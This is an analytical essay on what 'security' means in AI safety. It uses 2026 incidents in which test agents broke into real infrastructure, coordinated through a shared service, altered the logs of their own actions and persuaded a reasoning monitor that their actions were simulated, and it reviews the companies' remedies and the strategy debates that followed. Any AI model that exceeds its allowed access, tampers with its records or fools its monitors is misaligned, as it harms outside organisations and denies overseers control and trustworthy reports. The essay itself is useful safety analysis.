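The released products' safety depended on instructions and surrounding software that the test had removed. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software in place, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by up to a factor of 100. A model that behaves fairly well in a product can therefore be dangerous in a test of its abilities.

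Coral's exercise of writing the safety story in factual terms might have exposed the shared service as well. It would have meant replacing the reassuring "the agents are isolated" with "no agent can write anything that another agent can read", which an engineer could have checked and found false. The exercise helps less once somebody has found the problem. People at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board in May and June, but those in charge of the response on 5 July didn't understand its importance. Neither diagnosis helps much with that failure, which concerned who told whom and who had the power to stop a test.

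### What the companies changed

By the end of August, both companies had announced long lists of changes. Some limit what an agent can reach, which is secure architecture. Others remove a condition on which its good behaviour depended, which is closer to the security mindset. The main ones, including a further step that Anthropic took in October, are:

| Remedy | Company | Meaning of "security" |
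|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests have no internet access by default | Anthropic | Secure architecture |
| Internal evaluations have no live internet access (October) | Anthropic | Secure architecture |
| High-risk agents can't reach the internet even through another service | OpenAI | Secure architecture |
| Risky code runs in separate virtual machines behind two independent network barriers | OpenAI | Secure architecture |
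| Testers check before each test that the environment is sealed | Anthropic | Security mindset, applied to an architecture |
| Testers confirm that every task can be solved | Anthropic | Security mindset |
| Prompts give boundaries as instructions | Anthropic | Security mindset |
| Training rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken | OpenAI | Security mindset |
| Training teaches agents to distrust unauthorised orders from other agents | OpenAI | Security mindset |
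| Monitors watch agents at work and block actions or alert staff | Both | Some of each |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that prompts say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network and the model can get online. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that rewording the prompt won't be enough. Mythos 5 stopped its attack 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

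The training remedies carry a similar risk, because teaching a model not to repeat the particular misbehaviour that investigators found is another way of blocking attacks one by one. Anthropic has tried to go further by looking for training tasks that reward cheating. In April, before it knew of any of the incidents, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. When it deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, the model broke out of simulated sandboxes and attacked simulated companies. Faulty tasks are therefore a plausible cause of the real incidents, although Anthropic doesn't think they were the only cause.

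Monitoring is harder to classify, because a monitor limits what an agent can do but depends on a judgement about what the agent is doing. OpenAI now requires staff to pause a run after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Anthropic's live monitor reliably caught the behaviour in the company's incidents, but a separate monitor that reviews the models' reasoning afterwards missed Mythos 5, because the model's argument that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor too. A monitor that the agent can persuade does not meet OpenAI's aim of making its controls independent of one another.

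Anthropic cut off live internet access after finding a milder set of problems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required payment or a special key. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported the suspension two days later. The UK AI Security Institute also no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests.

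These restrictions protect outsiders immediately, but they make it harder to learn how a model will treat real websites, which many customers will let it use. Simulated websites are an imperfect substitute. When Anthropic re-created the Mythos 5 incident for its two newer models, the models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test couldn't show whether they would have avoided those actions on the real internet.

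## Arguments about AI strategy that turn on the word "security"

After the 2026 break-ins, people who said that AI companies needed better security could have meant sealed networks or models that stop when they reach a real system. This ambiguity matters more in an argument about strategy than in a list of remedies, which can include both. In an argument, a premise that is true of one meaning can seem to support a conclusion about the other.

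### Three definitions in one discussion

In 2023 the LessWrong user Noosphere89 published *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*. One section argues that the security mindset is inappropriate for AI, and quotes Quintin Pope at length. Pope observes that a neural network will usually still work if developers double its size or swap two neighbouring layers, whereas a rocket with a doubled fuel tank would explode. He argues that security software is as fragile as the rocket, since adding the salt to a password after hashing it, instead of before, makes the salt nearly useless.

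A commenter in the discussion *why we mostly don't need to worry about AI* objected that Pope and Noosphere89 seemed to be talking about good programming practice. The commenter pointed out that Schneier's essay began with a mail-order ant farm, which has nothing to do with software.

The objection is fair for these examples. They show that networks tolerate careless changes, but Coral's arithmetic was about inputs that somebody chooses, and a network that still works after losing some weights at random may fail on a carefully written prompt. It is less fair to Pope's whole case, because his argument that gradient descent doesn't adapt to defences is about adversaries.

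Another commenter offered a third definition, that real security professionals don't believe in a flaw until somebody demonstrates a working attack. Others answered that this is a norm for settling disputes, not a way of thinking. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, treated some crashes as security flaws without waiting for a demonstration, because it presumed that somebody could exploit at least a few of them. One reply defended the norm on the grounds that Mozilla could rely on tens of thousands of earlier attacks that began with similar crashes. Alignment researchers have no such record, and they don't agree on what the real problems are.

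The most useful comment pointed out that Bob can reasonably ask Alice for a demonstration if she claims that his software has a particular flaw, but she doesn't have to name a flaw to doubt his claim that he is almost certain there are no serious ones. Noosphere89 had claimed this kind of near-certainty, putting the chance of a friendly AI at over 99.99999%. That leaves less than one chance in ten million of failure, so an argument with ten independent assumptions could justify that confidence only if each had about one chance in 100 million of being false. Noosphere89 later withdrew support for that version of the post.

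*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* uses the term "security mindset" more loosely, describing MIRI's security mindset as an attempt to think of everything that could go wrong, which is closer to ordinary paranoia. But *Success without dignity*, which sketches how humanity could get through the arrival of advanced AI, uses the term correctly and acknowledges that its own plan lacks the security mindset.

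### Tunnels in office 18

None of those commenters mistook the security mindset for secure architecture, but a discussion of Ben Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) came closer to doing so. Pace imagines a prison where the staff have prisoners do maintenance work. If guards start watching office 17, they can reward good work there, but prisoners who want to dig a tunnel will dig it in office 18. Guards who watch 19 of 20 offices will see about 95% of the accidents and perhaps none of the tunnels.

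Pace concludes that understanding an AI slightly better may make it more useful without making it more secure. He wanted a design that would be "safe no matter how powerful the optimisation power against us". Such a design could be a system that withstands a hostile AI, or a way of building AI that never produces a hostile AI.

Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher whose views Pace was answering, replied that security is so difficult that developers should try to avoid creating a powerful adversary. They would still need very low failure rates, but nothing would be working against them. Another commenter explained that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating an adversary, and thinks developers need the security mindset mainly for that purpose, rather than for surviving a hostile AI that already exists.

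Shah found this helpful, and the remaining disagreement was practical. He agreed that a design which stays safe even if the AI suddenly becomes far more capable would be better, but expected it to take much more time and effort. Whether developers have that time is an empirical question that can't be settled by defining "security".

### Confusion that is only likely

The recorded confusion is therefore limited to a few online discussions, and the participants cleared up some of it themselves. More could arise, because *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reports that technical and policy writers often use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably or inconsistently. The paper assigns unintentional failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security. By that rule, Yudkowsky's work on AI goals would belong to safety, although he took its method from security.

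*Security-First AI* (2025) uses "security" to mean protecting an AI system from attack, which differs from both meanings that Yudkowsky and Foresight borrowed. 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* has one segment on why thieves would want AI models and another on the "absurd lack of security mindset" at some AI companies. Listeners might think these are the same problem. A reader who reviewed *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* thought computer security was one of the best places to learn about the difficulties of alignment, but said few writers had tried to connect the two fields carefully.

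The British government added another meaning of "security" on 14 February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. It rules out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and doesn't mention AI escaping human control.

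On the day of the press release, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He called losing control of advanced AI catastrophic. Someone who read only the press release might have concluded that the institute had dropped this subject. Ten days later, in a statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle argued that the new name "better reflects" what the team had always worked on.

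Critics read the new name as a change of policy. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the institute's original mandate. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* took a partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI.

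The government had made changes, including a new team on criminal misuse. But the name was misleading about the work on human control, since the institute ran the 2026 tests in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations without approval.

### Why the two camps seem to change places

In *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, Peter McCluskey found it odd that Yudkowsky and Foresight nearly reverse positions when the subject changes from AI risk to computer security. Yudkowsky thinks people need to make AI dramatically safer by the time it exceeds human intelligence, while Foresight seems willing to accept roughly the kinds of risk that earlier generations faced. On computer security, however, Foresight wants an ideal solution soon, and Yudkowsky is resigned to leaving the problem for advanced AIs to solve.

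"Security" seems to name two things here, and each side is strict about the one its plan depends on. Foresight's plan for voluntary exchange needs secure computers. Yudkowsky's plan depends on the AI's goals, because an AI with good goals could repair the world's software later, and he expects one with bad goals to get around any repairs people had made.

Both positions depend on how quickly AI improves. If progress is slow, people may live for years with AIs that can break into ordinary software but can't be trusted to repair it all, and Yudkowsky's patience about computer security would leave that software vulnerable in the meantime. Foresight's tolerance of ordinary risks is the more dangerous mistake if progress is sudden. McCluskey also traces much of the dispute to different expectations about how AI will develop. He thinks the main obstacles to AI safety, as to computer security, are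 apathy and confusion rather than bad people seeking power.

### Four tempting inferences

Better computer security is useful even if no box can hold a superintelligence, because most attackers are not superintelligences. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't, and a properly sealed network would have kept them in. Better security can also keep thieves from copying an AI model. This matters to Yudkowsky's plan because a careless group could otherwise take a careful group's work and finish first. Yudkowsky himself doesn't conclude that security is pointless, since he accepts containment as a second line of defence.

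The AI chapter of Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future* argues that secure computers would not make alignment unnecessary. It asks readers to pretend that they have achieved computer security, then discusses the dangers that remain. The chapter quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggests that an AI that had broken into computers might copy itself onto most of the world's machines, use stolen computing power to improve itself, develop new weapons, manipulate world leaders, or have people under its control use weapons of mass destruction. Secure computers would block the first two, but an AI could still attempt the others through people who willingly gave it access.

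The same chapter could also encourage this mistake with its claim that, if power stays spread out and all dealings are voluntary, people "need not worry" about what future minds want. That claim depends on interactions being voluntary, which secure computers alone can't guarantee. They can stop an AI from taking someone's money by breaking in, but not from tricking the owner into sending it. The chapter adds that cyber security should be the main concern while an intelligence has no machinery to act with. But an AI without machinery could persuade a person to do much of what machinery could.

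Yudkowsky's drone dialogue suggests the beginning of an argument for letting only a few groups build AI, since that would mean fewer careless rivals. That could be right, but the need for scrutiny doesn't establish it. Scrutiny works best when it includes people who didn't build the design. An outsider, for example, found the attack on HAWK.

The argument depends on both the number of projects and each project's chance of failure, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that any one project's failure would destroy the world and that no other project could prevent this. If ten projects each have an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A single project with a 5% chance is far safer. But if secrecy and a lack of critics raise the single project's chance of failure to 20%, three open projects with a 5% chance each are safer, because their combined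 chance of disaster is about 14%.

Values matter here too. Foresight's book treats even the best outcome of a takeover by one power as something to prevent "at all costs". McCluskey replies that he would much rather live under an AI dictator with Vladimir Putin's goals than be dead. Two people who agree completely about how to examine an AI could still disagree about how bad such a takeover would be.

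People who favour many AIs may make the opposite mistake of supposing that no single design needs much scrutiny when power is spread out. But a thousand companies may all use the same model and share its flaws. Duettmann's *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* discusses the Sybil attack, in which one attacker runs many false identities to gain a hidden majority. If 1,000 AIs vote on whether a plan is safe and one owner secretly runs 501 of them, the other 499 offer no protection. Collusion among AIs with different owners could have the same effect.

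Everyone depends on the software that keeps power spread out, so it needs more scrutiny than anything else. Foresight Institute acts as if it agrees, since its *2024 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* describes grants for work on both the security risks of AI and multipolar scenarios.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

There is a good case that the two meanings of "security" are the same here. Yudkowsky's self-improving AI is allowed to use only the methods on an approved list, which is least authority. A commenter on Pace's post attributed to MIRI the view that safety comes largely from an AI being unable to think about any topic except the ones its makers want, which applies least authority to thoughts.

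Looking for ways to abuse a program also tends to lead to limits on what it can do. In *Security Mindset*, a software security specialist describes asking programmers to write at least three "abuser stories" for every new feature, such as somebody ordering 2^64 + 1 items, or paying −$100 and expecting a refund. The obvious remedy in both cases is to restrict what the program will accept. People who design restrictions also need to imagine how someone might get around them, since a forgotten route through Java's libraries would have let CapDesk's hostile renderer escape.

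This view is right for individual safeguards, which lie on a scale according to what enforces them. Separate software, such as CaMeL's interpreter, is at one end because it blocks an action whatever the model intends. The AI's own wish to behave well is at the other end. An inability to think about certain topics lies somewhere in between.

The two standards of success don't lie on a single scale. An AI that would hurt people if it could do anything it liked fails the Omni Test. Every new restriction brings it closer to Foresight's standard, but no number of restrictions will make it pass the Omni Test, because the test concerns what the AI would do without them. Arguments about strategy are usually about when a system is safe enough to build or use, so this difference matters even when both sides recommend the same safeguard.

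### Duettmann's parcel and Nadella's brake

Two proposals combine the two meanings and show where the four differences are useful. Duettmann's *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* (April 2023) describes how she, Peterson and Miller were recasting alignment as a problem of secure cooperation between humans and AIs. It draws on the researcher Andrew Critch's idea of a boundary, such as a person's skin, the fence around a yard or a network's firewall. Respecting a boundary means affecting what lies behind it only in ways that the other side has allowed. For example, a customer who hands a delivery company one parcel, instead of giving it access to the whole house, risks only the parcel.

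In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), proposed in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies treat AI models like powerful employees who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He wanted companies to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it" by keeping the controls outside the model. Neely (2026) comments in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because ability and permission are separate questions.

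| | Duettmann | Nadella |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | The boundaries between people, programs and AIs | What a model can reach and do, and how the whole system behaves under attack |
| Whom to distrust | Anyone who receives a request | The model, whatever its provider promises |
| When the safeguards operate | Whenever one party makes a request of another | While the model is working for a company |
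| What counts as success | Parties affect one another only by consent | The company has to trust the model as little as possible |

Both proposals are mainly secure architecture, but Duettmann's standard of success also requires alignment. In an object-capability language, software enforces the boundary between two programs whatever either is trying to do, but no such software protects a person's skin or judgement. Duettmann hopes that very different minds will recognise the idea of a boundary, so that people can help AIs discover and respect the ones humans care about. An AI that respects boundaries when nothing forces it to has the right goals, at least in part, and somebody still has to work out how to build it. She leaves open how to extend Critch's mathematics to verbal consent, which an AI might obtain by manipulation.

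Nadella sets aside what he calls "the hard problem of alignment" so that companies can start with containment, but this doesn't mean he thinks alignment is unnecessary. He also borrows from the security mindset when he calls for constant tests of the whole system against attacks and unusual cases, and warns that using one model to watch another can produce "nested black boxes". He says no model should be the only check on its own work, and every important action should leave a record that the model can't alter. Protecting these records is a sensible precaution, because OpenAI's agents had begun to alter the records of their own actions.

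Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, pointed to a weaker part of the plan, Nadella's proposal that an authorised person be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. The brake works only if that person decides to use it, which was Yudkowsky's objection to relying on an operator with an off switch. OpenAI's on-call staff had a chance to stop a model during a test in June and advised letting the test continue.

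The row on timing shows another gap. Nadella's advice is for companies that use models in their work, but OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Even perfect controls at all of OpenAI's customers would not have stopped them. OpenAI would have had to apply the same rules to its own tests.
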